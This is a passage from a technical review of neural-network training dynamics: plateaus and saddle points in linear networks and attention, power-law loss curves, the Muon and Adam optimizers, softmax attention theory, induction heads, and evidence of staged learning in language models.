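The linear network had only the first plateau when its modes were equally strong, because it then learned them all at about the same time. With a starting strength of 0.0001, the sigmoid formula gives half-learning times of 7.9, 14.5 and 20.6τ when κ = 1, and 12.2τ for all three modes when κ = 0. The first plateau is longer when κ = 0 because the rescaling weakens the strongest mode. Random starting weights make the modes' starting strengths slightly unequal, but the ratio between them stays the same while they grow at the same exponential rate.

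In linear attention with 25 heads, equal strengths shortened the plateaus without removing them, because the heads still started at different sizes.

Adding neurons to the linear network hardly changed its loss curve, provided it had enough to learn every mode. More neurons give each mode a larger combined starting strength, but the wait before a mode is learned depends only on the logarithm of that strength. If each neuron's weights keep the same scale, ten times as many neurons shorten the wait by only about 1.15τ/s. Width matters more when the combined starting strength is no longer small, as in the simulations where Jacot and colleagues removed the plateaus by widening the network.

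Adding heads to linear attention shortened its plateaus. With more random draws from the same distribution, the largest head starts out larger and the next few are closer behind it. The equation dv/dt = v², in which a head starting at v₀ takes off at time 1/v₀, gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose the heads' starting sizes are spread evenly over the quantiles of a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.01, ignoring signs:

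| | Three largest starting sizes | Take-off times |
|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 0.0115, 0.0067, 0.0032 | 87, 148, 314 |
| 25 heads | 0.0207, 0.0177, 0.0157 | 48, 57, 64 |

With 25 heads, the first head takes off almost twice as early, and the gaps between successive heads shrink from 61 and 166 to 8 and 7. Zhang and colleagues present this as a benefit of scaling up linear attention but not linear networks. This benefit depends on drawing the starting weights from the same distribution regardless of the number of heads. Shrinking the starting weights as heads are added makes the plateaus longer again.

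### A smooth curve made of many steps

Three modes can produce three visible steps, but a realistic task may have thousands of modes. Nam and colleagues worked out what the total loss then looks like in their model of parity skills. Let the kth most common skill occur with frequency p_k, proportional to k^(−(α+1)). If every skill has a target strength of one and starts at u₀, its strength u_k follows the earlier sigmoid with an initial growth rate of 2p_k/τ, and

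loss = ½ Σ p_k (1 − u_k)².

The wait for each skill is proportional to 1/p_k, or k^(α+1). By time t, the model has therefore learned roughly the first k* skills, where k* grows as t^(1/(α+1)). The loss that remains comes from the rarer skills. Their frequencies add up to an amount proportional to k*^(−α), so

loss ∝ t^(−α/(α+1)).

This is a power law, the smooth kind of curve that researchers often observe in large models. For α = 0.6 the exponent is −0.375, so ten times as much training divides the loss by about 2.4. The individual steps are still there:

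| Skill | Half-learning time (first skill = 1) | Share of the starting loss | Loss left once learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 44% | 56% |
| 2nd | 3.0 | 14% | 42% |
| 10th | 40 | 1.1% | 18% |
| 100th | 1,585 | 0.03% | 4.6% |

The later steps stop being visible because each is tiny compared with the total and because they begin to overlap. With u₀ = 0.0001, the second skill is 90 per cent learned before the third reaches 10 per cent, but the third is still being learned when the fourth passes 10 per cent.

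The power law held in simulations of the model, except where there were too few skills. With α = 0.1, rare skills account for so much of the loss that even 50,000 skills were not enough, and the loss fell faster than the formula predicts. In a transformer trained on five skills with α = 0.9, the time at which the kth skill began to emerge grew as k^1.9, as the model predicts. Two-layer networks took longer than the model to finish learning a skill because they spread it over several neurons that grew at different rates, which smooths each step further.

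A smooth loss curve therefore does not rule out stages, as Martin and colleagues' result for a continuous range of singular values also showed. But a power law is not evidence of stages either. The derivation requires only that each skill's error depend on time through the product p_k·t. This is also true of a model with a single weight per skill, whose errors shrink exponentially without a plateau, and its total loss falls with the same exponent. Distinguishing between learning with and without plateaus requires measuring the skills separately.

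### Muon and the loss of ordering

The optimizer can remove the stages even when the weights start small and the modes differ in strength. Muon equalizes the singular values of each update, keeping the gradient's directions but discarding its size, so it doesn't slow down near saddles or on weak modes. DeepSeek used Muon to train its V4 model.

Dragutinović and colleagues analysed a simplified version that leaves out momentum, the averaging of gradients over recent steps, and makes the singular values exactly equal. For a two-layer linear network with white inputs, they give a result that they credit largely to Vasudeva and colleagues. In suitable units of time, both layers' weights for each mode grow at a constant rate of one until the mode is learned, so

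u(t) = min(t², s).

Modes with singular values 4, 2 and 1 all grow together, and the network finishes learning them at times 2, 1.41 and 1. The weakest mode is learned first, whereas gradient descent learns it last. The starting scale no longer matters as long as it is small.

In linear attention with separate rank-one keys and queries, each head grows in proportion to time t until it reaches its final size, which in long contexts is λ^(−1/3) for a direction with eigenvalue λ. For eigenvalues of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the heads finish growing at times 1.36, 1.49, 1.71 and 2.15. The last head takes 1.6 times as long as the first, compared with 16 times as long under gradient flow from equal starting sizes.

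The attention result assumes that each head starts out aligned with its own eigenvector. This assumption is mild under gradient flow, because small random weights align by themselves during the first plateau. Dragutinović and colleagues note that simplified Muon grows all directions equally, so this alignment does not happen. In their simulations without the assumption, the heads still all grew together, but the formulas are not proved for that case.

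Ignoring the size of the gradient also makes a mode's strength oscillate around its target. Once the mode is almost learned, the small remaining error still triggers a full-sized step. Adding momentum did not stop the oscillations.

### What training loses without the stages

Learning simple parts first can steer a network towards structure that examples share. Dragutinović and colleagues looked for tasks where this matters, and compared Muon, or a simplified version of it, with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on random batches.

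One test used the routing task described earlier but trained each input domain with only two of the seven output domains, leaving 35 of the 49 routes untrained. Both optimizers fitted the trained routes perfectly. With SGD, the network also generalized to the untrained ones, and its shared matrix had a rank of about four, the dimension of the underlying task. With simplified Muon, the network failed on them, and its shared matrix had a much higher effective rank. Equalizing the singular values removes the advantage that shared pathways have in the race under gradient descent.

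The second task was to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of a fixed size. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a two-layer softmax transformer, with two heads per layer, on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and tested it on −2. The model trained with SGD did nearly as well on −2 as on 2, but the model trained with Muon did poorly. The SGD model relied mostly on one head, while the Muon model used both more equally. Making the weights learn in a set order helped the Muon model, though presenting the training data in a set order did not. This improvement is stronger evidence than the comparison with SGD alone that Muon did poorly partly because its weights did not learn in order.

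The third experiment shows that learning the stronger feature first, as SGD does, can also do harm. It helps only if that feature is the one we want the network to use. Each training image contained a handwritten digit and a single lit pixel whose position revealed the correct label. When the pixel was faint enough, SGD relied mainly on the digit for much of training, and its best accuracy on images without the pixel was higher than Muon's. When the pixel was bright enough, Muon's best accuracy on those images was higher.

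These experiments are small enough to run in minutes on one graphics processor, and Dragutinović and colleagues leave open whether Muon has the same drawbacks in large models.

### Adam

Transformers are more often trained with Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. This should also shorten plateaus. If we simplify Adam so that every weight moves at a constant speed in the direction that lowers the loss, the two weights a and b grow in proportion to t and their product in proportion to t², just as under simplified Muon. In a full matrix, however, Adam rescales individual weights, and a mode is usually spread over many of them, so the formulas for Muon do not apply to Adam.

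The experimental evidence on Adam here is limited and mixed. Nam and colleagues switched from SGD to Adam in one experiment because it made escape from nearly flat saddles more likely. But they also describe earlier work by Michaud and colleagues in which a ReLU network trained with Adam still learned different parity skills in separate, sudden transitions. In the pixel experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues found that SGD reached a higher peak accuracy on the digits alone than Adam did, as it had in the comparison with Muon. Adam may therefore weaken the preference for the stronger feature without eliminating the stages. Waiting times calculated for gradient flow are unlikely to hold for a transformer trained with Adam.

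## How much of the theory survives softmax attention?

Real transformers pass their attention scores through softmax, which removes a property that made linear attention solvable. The output of a linear attention head is a polynomial in its weights, so a few averages over the data, such as Λ², determine the gradient throughout training. Softmax exponentiates the scores, and the power series of an exponential has terms of every degree. The gradient then depends on averages that change with the weights, and the model no longer exactly matches a linear network.

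Second, a softmax head with tiny weights still does something. When the scores are small,

weight on token m ≈ (1/N) · (1 + score of m − mean score).

For example, scores of 0.02 and 0 give weights of 0.505 and 0.495. The head's output is therefore roughly the plain average of the value vectors, which involves only the value weights, plus linear attention with the mean score subtracted, which multiplies the value, key and query weights together. If all the weights are about 0.01, the gradient for the value weights can be of order one, while the gradients for the key and query weights contain two small factors and are about 0.0001. The model can then learn the value weights first, provided that the plain average helps with the task.

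Softmax also breaks one of the two conservation laws. Doubling a head's keys and halving its queries leaves the scores unchanged, so gradient flow still conserves |k|² − |q|². But doubling the keys and halving the values now changes the output, so |k|² − v² is no longer constant.

### When the plain average is no help

In in-context regression, the query is independent of the earlier inputs and has mean zero, so the average of the outputs in the context is uncorrelated with the correct answer. Only the linear-attention part matters at first, so we might expect softmax to change little. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2025 by adding softmax to their two kinds of layer, with the same data and set-up. In six runs of each, the loss dropped once with merged key-query weights and several times with separate rank-one keys and queries. Training was much slower between the drops but did not always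 stop. These results come from simulations and have not been backed by a theorem.

Proofs for softmax attention usually need stronger assumptions. Zhang and colleagues point out that many assume layer-by-layer training, restricted weights or specially chosen data. In an early example from 2024, Siyu Chen and colleagues analyzed multi-head softmax attention learning several regression tasks at once. They assumed that the initial weights share singular directions with the tasks, which reduces gradient flow to equations for the singular values of each head. They proved that training has three phases: a slow warm-up, an emergence phase in which each head specializes in one task and the loss falls quickly, and final convergence.

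### Transformers with diagonal weights

Boix-Adserà and colleagues kept softmax, several layers and several heads, but made the key, query, value and output matrices of every head diagonal and trained only these. (The output matrix maps a head's result back to the token dimension.) Each key weight then multiplies one query weight, and each value weight multiplies one output weight. The network depends on the trained weights only through these products, so each pair (u, v) obeys

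du/dt = v·g,  dv/dt = u·g,

where g is the rate at which the loss falls as the product uv increases. The rest of the network affects only g. It can be any twice-differentiable function, which allows softmax but not ReLU.

These equations conserve u² − v², as in the two-weight network. If the weights start at size α, the first pair reaches a size that doesn't depend on α after a time of about ln(1/α)/|g|. The network then settles at the next stationary point in bounded time, so for small α it spends almost all of training on plateaus. Later stages follow the rule described earlier for coordinates A, B and C, and at most one new pair becomes active in each stage. In a transformer, each stage therefore raises the rank of one key-query or value-output product, in one head, by at most one.

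The theorem assumes that no two pairs become active at the same time, that each stationary point is a strict minimum for the active weights, and that small disturbances do not change where a stage ends. The researchers tested these assumptions by training a single diagonal head to imitate another one on 1,000 random sequences of ten tokens. They varied α from 0.1 down to 10⁻³². The loss curves approached a fixed staircase as α shrank, and some steps were already visible at α = 0.01. When the researchers added noise to the active weights during a plateau, training soon brought the weights back.

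The equations also imply that some value-output pair in a head must grow before any of its key-query pairs. While the head's value-output products are zero, its attention pattern has no effect on the loss, so g is zero for all its key-query pairs. For in-context regression, g is also zero for the value-output pairs, because the plain average is uninformative, so no pair becomes active within any constant multiple of ln(1/α). Four small factors have to grow together, which takes time of order 1/α², so the theorem does not describe this task's plateau.

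The same paper also looked for a gradual rise in rank without the restrictions. The models had ordinary matrices and standard starting weights, and the researchers trained all the layers with Adam:

| Model | Data | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, 6 layers of 8 heads | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 500 epochs |
| Vision transformer, Base size | ImageNet | 360 epochs |
| GPT-2 | WikiText-103 (encyclopedia articles) | 3 epochs |

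Standard starting weights have high rank, so the researchers measured the stable rank of the change in each head's weight products since the start. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For example, singular values of 2, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.5. In every model, the stable rank of the change rose gradually and stayed small compared with that of the starting matrices. For comparison, the product of two random matrices of the size used in the smaller vision model (512 by 128) has a stable rank of at least about 25. Starting that model from smaller weights made the increments clearer and lowered the final rank.

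These experiments support the view that training changes attention in a few directions at first and in more later. But a gradual rise in stable rank does not show that directions appear one at a time, with a plateau before each. The theorem also does not cover the cross-entropy loss used in these experiments, because under that loss the weights may grow forever instead of settling at a stationary point.

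### Values first, attention second

We can see values and attention learn in turn only in a task where the plain average is useful. *Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses sequences in which each token repeats the previous one with probability λ and is otherwise drawn at random with fixed frequencies π. One token is common and the others are equally rare. The one-layer model has an embedding matrix, softmax attention with separate keys and queries, and an output matrix that serves as the value weights.

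While attention is uniform, the model averages the embeddings of the whole context. In a long context this average is always the same, because every sequence has the token frequencies π. The embedding and output matrices therefore train like a two-layer linear network with a single mode. If there are d tokens, its singular value is

s = ‖π‖ · ‖π − 1/d‖,

which is about 0.46 for the frequencies 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01 that they used in experiments. From starting weights of size ε, both matrices become nearly rank one after a time proportional to ln(1/ε), while the keys and queries stay close to their starting size.

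The model then approaches a saddle where it predicts the frequencies π after every sequence, even though tokens tend to repeat. Linearizing the gradient flow there shows that the embedding and output matrices are stable but the keys and queries are not. Along one shared direction, the key and query weights each grow at a rate proportional to the other, as a and b did in the two-weight network. The resulting attention scores are proportional to ππᵀ, so every token attends most to the most common token, which is the "focus" in the paper's title.

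In the next stage, "dilution", the embeddings are still nearly rank one. The common token and the rare tokens now move in opposite directions along that single dimension, which weakens the rare tokens' attention to the common one. If the rare tokens are exactly equally frequent, training can reach a point where the linearized equations have no growing direction out of rank one. Unequal frequencies remove this obstacle. For three tokens, Chen and colleagues proved that a frequency difference of size δ creates an escape direction with a growth rate proportional to δ. A second embedding direction can then appear, and the model can begin to distinguish the rare tokens from one another.

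The proofs cover the behaviour near each of these points, but only simulations support the transitions between them and the claim that the cycle repeats for the second most common token, then the third. In the synthetic experiments, the stages came in the predicted order. The paper also reports results from training the same simplified model on WikiText and on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. In one WikiText example, the token "continue" first spread its attention, then focused on whitespace, spread its attention again and finally attended to itself. This matches the predicted pattern, but the paper tracks only a few selected tokens.

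### Heads that start as copies

With several heads, softmax attention can reach its first plateau differently from linear attention. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) trained one-layer transformers to predict a token from the previous twelve. They divided the twelve positions into three groups of four, each influencing the next token through its own matrix, and scaled the matrices so that the nearest group mattered most and the farthest least.

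With three heads, attention was uniform at the start. By step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the most important group. By step 300, one of them had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group. The researchers also trained transformers that could see only the last four, eight or twelve tokens. The full model's predictions first came close to those of the four-token model, then the eight-token model and finally the twelve-token model.

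Their theory replaces this task with regression on independent inputs, and each head's attention depends only on position. Each important position k has its own feature matrix, with norm m_k, and these matrices are mutually orthogonal. Fitting the value matrices and attention patterns then becomes a tensor factorization problem, a three-dimensional counterpart of matrix factorization. If the value matrices start at zero and attention starts uniform over N positions, only the value matrices change at first. They learn a mixture of all the feature matrices at a rate proportional to 1/N. The score of position k then rises, relative to a position that carries no information, at a rate proportional to m_k², so doubling the strength of a position's features quadruples the rate.

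These equations have no saddle at the uniform starting point, because the value weights have a nonzero gradient there. An experiment on the original task confirmed that training can leave such a point without a random perturbation: a simplified transformer learned the first pattern even when every value and attention weight started at zero. A deep linear network or a linear attention layer that started at zero would stay there.

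But that transformer never learned a second pattern. Its heads started out identical and stayed that way, on the invariant manifold of equal units described earlier. Unlike the plateaus in Zhang and colleagues' 2026 simulations, its first plateau lies near a state in which the heads are copies of one another, all attending to the same position and each contributing part of the output.

Yüksel and colleagues proved that identical heads converge to this shared solution if the most important position has an initial lead. Heads that start within a small distance ε of one another stay close for a time proportional to ln(1/ε). For the next stage, Yüksel and colleagues studied one head that has already moved slightly away from the rest. They showed that this head converges to the second position under the further approximation that the other heads' value matrices adjust instantly. The proof assumes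 that the head doesn't drift back, so it doesn't explain how every head in a randomly initialized transformer leaves the group.

The theory also predicts that the remaining heads learn the departing head's new features with the opposite sign. While the departing head learns these features, it still gives some attention to the old position, where they cause errors, and the remaining heads cancel those errors. The simplified transformer showed the same negative alignment on the original task.

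Making the groups equally important reduced the number of stages from three to two. One pattern still came first, because of random differences between the heads, and the other two appeared together. Smaller training sets also reduced the number of stages. With 600 training sequences, even after the model had begun to fit noise, it gave very little weight to the third group.

### Predictors that use a shorter context

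The patterns in that task were the same in every sequence. In an in-context Markov chain, each sequence has its own random rule for choosing the next token, so the model has to count what followed earlier occurrences of the current token. A k-gram predictor finds earlier occurrences of the last k − 1 tokens in the sequence and predicts the next token from the frequencies of the tokens that followed them. In 2024, Edelman and colleagues found that transformers learn these predictors in order of increasing k, starting with overall token frequencies (k = 1).

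*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) showed why training slows down at predictors that use too few of the preceding tokens. Suppose the next token depends on the last two, and c follows "a b" with probability 0.9 but "d b" with probability 0.1. If the two pairs are equally common, a model that looks only at b predicts c with probability 0.5, which is 0.4 too low after "a b" and 0.4 too high after "d b". The gradient averages each error multiplied by the prediction's sensitivity to the weights. If this sensitivity is the same after both pairs, the two errors cancel.

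To make this precise, the researchers used a two-layer attention-only transformer. The first-layer heads attend to tokens by relative position alone, and the second layer compares the retrieved tokens and copies what followed, using a fixed value matrix. For each k, they constructed weights that implement the k-gram predictor by switching off the heads for older tokens. Because the attention scores are large, softmax puts almost all its weight on the matching places, and the rest contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The sensitivity then depends only on the last k − 1 tokens. They proved that the gradient at these weights vanishes as the context length and the size of the attention scores go to infinity together.

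In their test, each next token depended on the previous two. The model had two first-layer heads and was trained with Adam for 16,384 steps on sequences of 32 tokens, with five possible tokens. Both heads began with uniform attention. On the next plateau both attended to the previous token, and then one moved to the token before that. Yüksel and colleagues' experiments also had a stage with two copies of the same head. The theorem allows this, because copying a useful head does not bring in any older tokens.

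This result extends the idea of fixed points inherited from smaller networks to a two-layer softmax model, but it describes only the loss landscape. Varre and colleagues did not prove that training visits these points in order, or calculate how long it stays near each one. They call the points "near-stationary" because a small gradient remains at any finite context length.

### A slope where the saddle should be

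That small gradient can determine how long the plateau lasts. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied two-layer transformers on Markov chains with ten states. When training included enough different chains, the model first predicted the overall frequencies of the states. After a plateau, the loss fell sharply as an induction head formed and the model began to use pairs of neighbouring states.

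To analyse the drop, they used the symmetry between the states to reduce an attention-only transformer to eight weights and a set of positional biases. Two quantities dominated the transition, a, which measures how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state, and b, which measures how strongly the second layer attends to positions right after earlier occurrences of the current state. An induction head requires both. If we replace sums over the sequence with their expected values, the first term in the loss that depends on a and b is proportional to −ab. This gives the same saddle as in the two-weight network, which seems to confirm Singh and colleagues' suggestion that the plateau before an induction head forms may indicate a saddle point.

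A more careful calculation adds two small terms, one proportional to −a and the other to −b. The first arises because a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to a state after two steps. The state before the current one is therefore a slightly better guess for the next state than an average state, so attending to it helps a little even when b is zero.

The term in b has a similar origin. Suppose a certain state often follows the current one. Wherever this follower appears, the current state probably came just before it, so the average of everything up to that point contains slightly more of the current state than usual. The second layer can use this excess to find the followers even while a is zero. At position i the excess is about 1/i, and adding it up over the sequence gives a logarithm. Near the plateau,

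da/dt ≈ F/(3N),  db/dt ≈ I·S_N/(3N),

where S_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N is roughly ln N. The constants F and I are positive and depend on how the chains are drawn, and F is about 0.08 here.

Both quantities therefore grow steadily from the beginning, rather than exponentially from their starting values. The loss drops when b becomes large enough for softmax to respond strongly, which takes a time proportional to N/ln N. Increasing the context length from 256 to 1,024 thus makes the plateau about 3.2 times longer.

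We can see how this corrects the simple picture by adding a slope to the two-weight saddle. Let da/dt = b + c and db/dt = a + c, and start both weights at the same size. The time for them to reach one is then:

| Starting size | No slope (c = 0) | Slope c = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 6.8 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 18.4 | 6.9 |

At a pure saddle, the wait to escape grows without limit as the starting weights shrink. With a slope, the wait levels off at a length determined by the slope. The slope also determines the direction of escape. At a pure saddle, making a and b both negative lowers the loss as much as making them both positive, so about half of the random starts that escape would go in the negative direction, which is wrong for an induction head. A start at −0.0001 goes that way only when there is no slope.

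Gibson and colleagues tested the explanation by replacing the second-to-last state of each sequence with a new random draw, which removes the slope in *a* but leaves the long-range statistics intact. As predicted, *b* still grew in proportion to time, while *a* grew in proportion to time squared, because it now could not start growing until *b* had. The dependence on context length also held in a two-layer transformer with ordinary attention, trained by gradient descent with momentum and without the fully connected part of its first layer. It did not hold with more sophisticated optimizers and other ways of encoding position, so it cannot yet predict plateau lengths in standard transformers.

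The slopes shrink roughly as 1/N, which agrees with Varre and colleagues' theorem that the gradient vanishes in long contexts. A loss plateau and a two-part circuit are therefore not enough to show that training is escaping a true saddle. To find out, we would have to vary the initialization scale and the context length and see which one changes how long the plateau lasts.

### Symmetric data and competing circuits

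The invariant manifolds described so far come from features of the architecture, such as interchangeable heads. Symmetries in the data can create others. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks whose rules do not depend on which tokens appear or exactly where the relevant groups of tokens are. In associative recall, a model that has read "a b … a" should answer b whatever a and b are.

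If renaming the tokens leaves the data unchanged, it must also leave the average gradient unchanged. This symmetry is the basis of a proof that the key-query and output weights stay within the span of a small set of matrices if they start there. Each matrix has a simple meaning, such as "attend to the previous position", and a two-layer transformer with one head per layer has 28 of them. The proof assumes orthogonal embeddings for tokens and positions, merged key-query weights and fixed value matrices. The evidence that ordinary starting weights approach the span is only experimental.

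In the simulations, four of the 28 directions accounted for most of the learning. Three of them together form an induction head, and the fourth stores fixed associations between tokens, such as a first name and its usual surname. When training was restricted to these four directions, learning followed nearly the same course as in the full network.

The memorized associations formed first and slowed the induction head down. Once they are in place, the induction head receives only a fraction

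f + (1 − f)·r

of its original gradient, where f is the share of queries about rare tokens that the model cannot memorize, and r is the share of common tokens followed by something other than their usual partner. If both are 10 per cent, the fraction is 19 per cent. This is the race between pathways from the section on gated networks. The fraction is exact only for very large vocabularies and fully learned associations. Repeating the relevant pair b times in a long context multiplies the induction head's gradient by about b.

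Gibson and colleagues found a similar competition when they limited the number of Markov chains used in training. With fewer than about 94 chains, the transformer memorized the chains and did not form an induction head. Near this threshold, some random starts led to an induction head early in training, while others produced none within 50,000 steps. Slowing down only the attention to the previous state roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the network information about which chain it was seeing, which speeds up memorization, raised the threshold tenfold. Both changes favour memorization, so the direction of the shifts supports the idea that memorization competes with forming an induction head.

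The starting weights can also determine which of several equivalent circuits a transformer learns. A three-layer transformer with one head per layer can build an induction head from any two of its layers. Musat and colleagues varied two of the starting weights and mapped which circuit the model learned. In some cases, a larger starting weight in one circuit helped a second circuit form, apparently by suppressing the second circuit's competitor.

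### Which tools carried over

The tools that depend on symmetry carried over best to softmax attention. It still has fixed points inherited from narrower networks, and identical heads stay identical during training. Keys and queries still have a conserved quantity, as do values and output weights when the weights are diagonal. Linearization also works near a given fixed point. In Chen and colleagues' model, it recovers a two-layer linear network for the first stage and the two-weight equations for the second. Outside the diagonal case, however, none of these analyses proves that training from ordinary random weights goes all the way from one stage to the next.

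The tools that rely on fixed data statistics mostly do not carry over to softmax attention. For merged linear attention with white inputs, a sigmoid gives the whole loss curve from quantities that we can calculate before training, but no formula does this for a softmax layer. The formulas for waiting times apply only where the gradient is exactly zero. When uniform attention already carries a little information, the gradient on the plateau is not zero, and the waiting time depends on the context length even if the weights start at zero.

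## Do transformers trained on real data learn this way?

The idea that real transformers learn like deep linear networks combines three claims: they learn simple structure before complex structure, they gain some abilities abruptly, and both happen because training passes near saddle points. Evidence about order or abruptness does not settle the claim about saddles, because a model with one weight per skill learns common skills before rare ones without any saddle, and an ability can seem to appear suddenly just because of how researchers score it. Studies of language models provide strong evidence on order, mixed evidence on abruptness and very little on saddles.

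### Short patterns before long ones

*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) tested Pythia, a family of public language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at many points in training. The researchers generated two kinds of artificial text. One matched the training data only in how often each token appears, and the other also matched how often each pair of neighbouring tokens appears. A model that has learned only token frequencies predicts the first kind as well as possible, while a model that has also learned grammar does worse on it.

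The loss on both kinds of text reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, earlier for the single-token text. It then rose until about step 1,024, presumably because the models had begun to predict structure that the artificial text lacked. In the larger models it later fell again, around when they began to infer the kind of text from the context. Changing the random seed made almost no difference.

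Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, traced this order to longer word sequences. They took 1,418 snapshots of models during training and compared the probabilities the models gave to words in ordinary sentences with n-gram probabilities, which depend only on a word and the n − 1 words before it. The match with single-word frequencies peaked first, then the match with word pairs, and so on up to five-word sequences, the longest they tested.

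They also trained a transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model (a modern recurrent network) on the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the three models' predictions correlated at 0.93 or higher. Mamba and RWKV have no softmax attention, so attention can't be the cause of this order.

Some patterns depend on several words together, wherever they appear. "Not" and "bad" both sound negative, for instance, but "not bad" is mild praise. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers learn interactions among few words before interactions among many. They first trained special attention networks whose depth limits how many tokens can interact. The limit is 3 tokens with two layers, 9 with four and 33 with six. From each network they sampled a "clone" of the TinyStories dataset that keeps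 only interactions up to that network's limit.

They then trained an ordinary four-layer transformer on the real stories to fill in missing words, and tested it on the clones:

| Test text | When the loss stopped improving much |
|---|---|
| Interactions among up to 3 tokens | about 10,000 steps |
| Up to 9 tokens | about 30,000 steps |
| Up to 33 tokens | still improving at 100,000 steps |
| Sampled from an ordinary transformer | still improving at 100,000 steps |

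Rende and colleagues found a similar order with encyclopedia articles. The loss on a clone could stay flat while the model is still changing, because new improvements could cancel the kind of declines in performance that Belrose and colleagues saw. Rende and colleagues also could not rule out that their sampling method left unwanted correlations in the clones.

The same paper shows that a model can learn in this order without plateaus. On synthetic data in which four tokens interact, a three-layer version of the special network paused at the best two-token fit and again at the best three-token fit. Its last layer changed first, then the middle one and then the first. This resembles saddle-to-saddle dynamics. But the loss of a two-layer model trained to predict the next token of real stories fell in one smooth decay. The model still learned the low-order interactions first, and its loss on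 the low-order clones levelled off within 500 steps.

Belrose and colleagues explain learning in order of complexity without relying on saddles. They write the average loss as a sum over statistics of the data, starting with averages, then products of two inputs, then products of three, and so on. They prove that for text these statistics are equivalent to n-gram frequencies. The term for products of n inputs carries a factor of 1/n!, so the low-order terms should dominate early in training. This is an intuition rather than a proof about gradient descent. But since it doesn't require saddles, we can't determine whether training passes near them just from seeing that a model learns in order of complexity.

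### Abrupt changes made of gradual parts

Some improvements look sudden only because of how researchers measure them. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. As the chance of getting each token right rises from 50 to 80 and then to 95 per cent, the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.1 to 11 and then to 60 per cent. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that reports of sudden new abilities were artefacts of such measures. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues accept this explanation for some cases but not all, because sharp changes also appear in continuous measures, in losses on individual examples and inside the models.

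The rise in in-context learning that Olsson and colleagues found is one such case, since they measured it as a difference between two losses. They also tested its cause by changing the architecture so that a single layer could form the whole induction circuit. According to Barez and colleagues, one-layer models then learned to use context, which they otherwise never do, and the change came earlier in deeper models. This is stronger evidence than removing induction heads from a trained model, because it shows that the ability depends on how easily the circuit can form. The result is consistent with the idea that a two-part circuit is slow to start forming, but it does not show that the slow start is a saddle.

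In 2024, Angelica Chen and colleagues found a comparable event in a model trained to fill in missing words. Attention heads that follow grammatical relations emerged during a sharp drop in the loss, before the model improved on a test of grammar. Suppressing these heads delayed the improvement.

Most changes are too small to see in the overall loss, as in the earlier power-law example. To find them, Kangaslahti and colleagues grouped training examples whose losses changed together. Some groups corresponded to concepts that the model learned abruptly, although the overall loss curve showed no corresponding change.

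A model's predictions can change abruptly even when its parts change gradually. In Singh and colleagues' small transformer, many heads gradually became induction heads, and their contributions largely added up. If, for example, one head raises the score of the correct label by 0.5 relative to the only alternative, softmax gives that label a probability of 62 per cent. Eight such heads together raise the score by 4 and the probability to 98 per cent, so the predictions can change quickly while each head grows slowly.

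Many heads growing together fits poorly with the simplest version of the saddle account, because in linear attention with small starting weights, one head outgrows the others before the loss drops. It looks more like the groups of near-identical heads that Yüksel and colleagues described, or like training from starting weights too large for one head to get far ahead.

### Looking for the saddle itself

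Near a saddle, the gradient should be small and the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) should have a negative eigenvalue, meaning the loss curves downwards in some direction. Researchers have found both properties in small transformers.

Varre and colleagues measured the size of the gradient while training two-layer transformers on sequences in which each token depends on the two before it. The gradient stayed small on each plateau and spiked during the jump to the next. A series of saddles would produce this pattern, but so would a gentle slope like the one in Gibson and colleagues' model of induction heads.

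*Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026) also measured the curvature. In its task, a six-character string has K possible answers, and a two-character selector determines which is correct. A four-layer transformer with about 600,000 parameters soon learned the possible answers, but ignored the selector and guessed evenly among them, which gives a loss of ln K. The loss stayed on this plateau for thousands of steps, then dropped almost to zero. With K = 20, the smallest Hessian eigenvalue on the plateau was about −0.005 and the largest was about 2.8. After training converged, the smallest was positive.

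This is good evidence that the plateau lay near a saddle. The model also began to use the selector about halfway through the plateau, much as the weights of a linear network grow while its loss is still flat. At that point it had solved none of 200 sampled strings. It then learned nearly all of them within a period about half as long as the plateau, which suggests that it uses one shared circuit to solve them.

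However, the length of the wait does not follow gradient flow. Raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.002 should have cut the wait to about a seventh as many steps, but it grew from 2,100 to 7,550. Sahasrabudhe suggests that noise from the random batches keeps the model from lining up with the shallow escape direction. The wait also grew slightly faster than the size of the dataset, and he has no explanation for this. Most of these results come from single runs, and the waits varied widely where he repeated runs.

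A negative eigenvalue is much less informative in large language models. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured curvature during the training of language models with up to 787 million parameters. It found negative curvature throughout, though at most checkpoints the most negative eigenvalue was less than a tenth the size of the largest positive one. Because negative curvature is always present, it cannot by itself show that a model is on a plateau or about to leave one.

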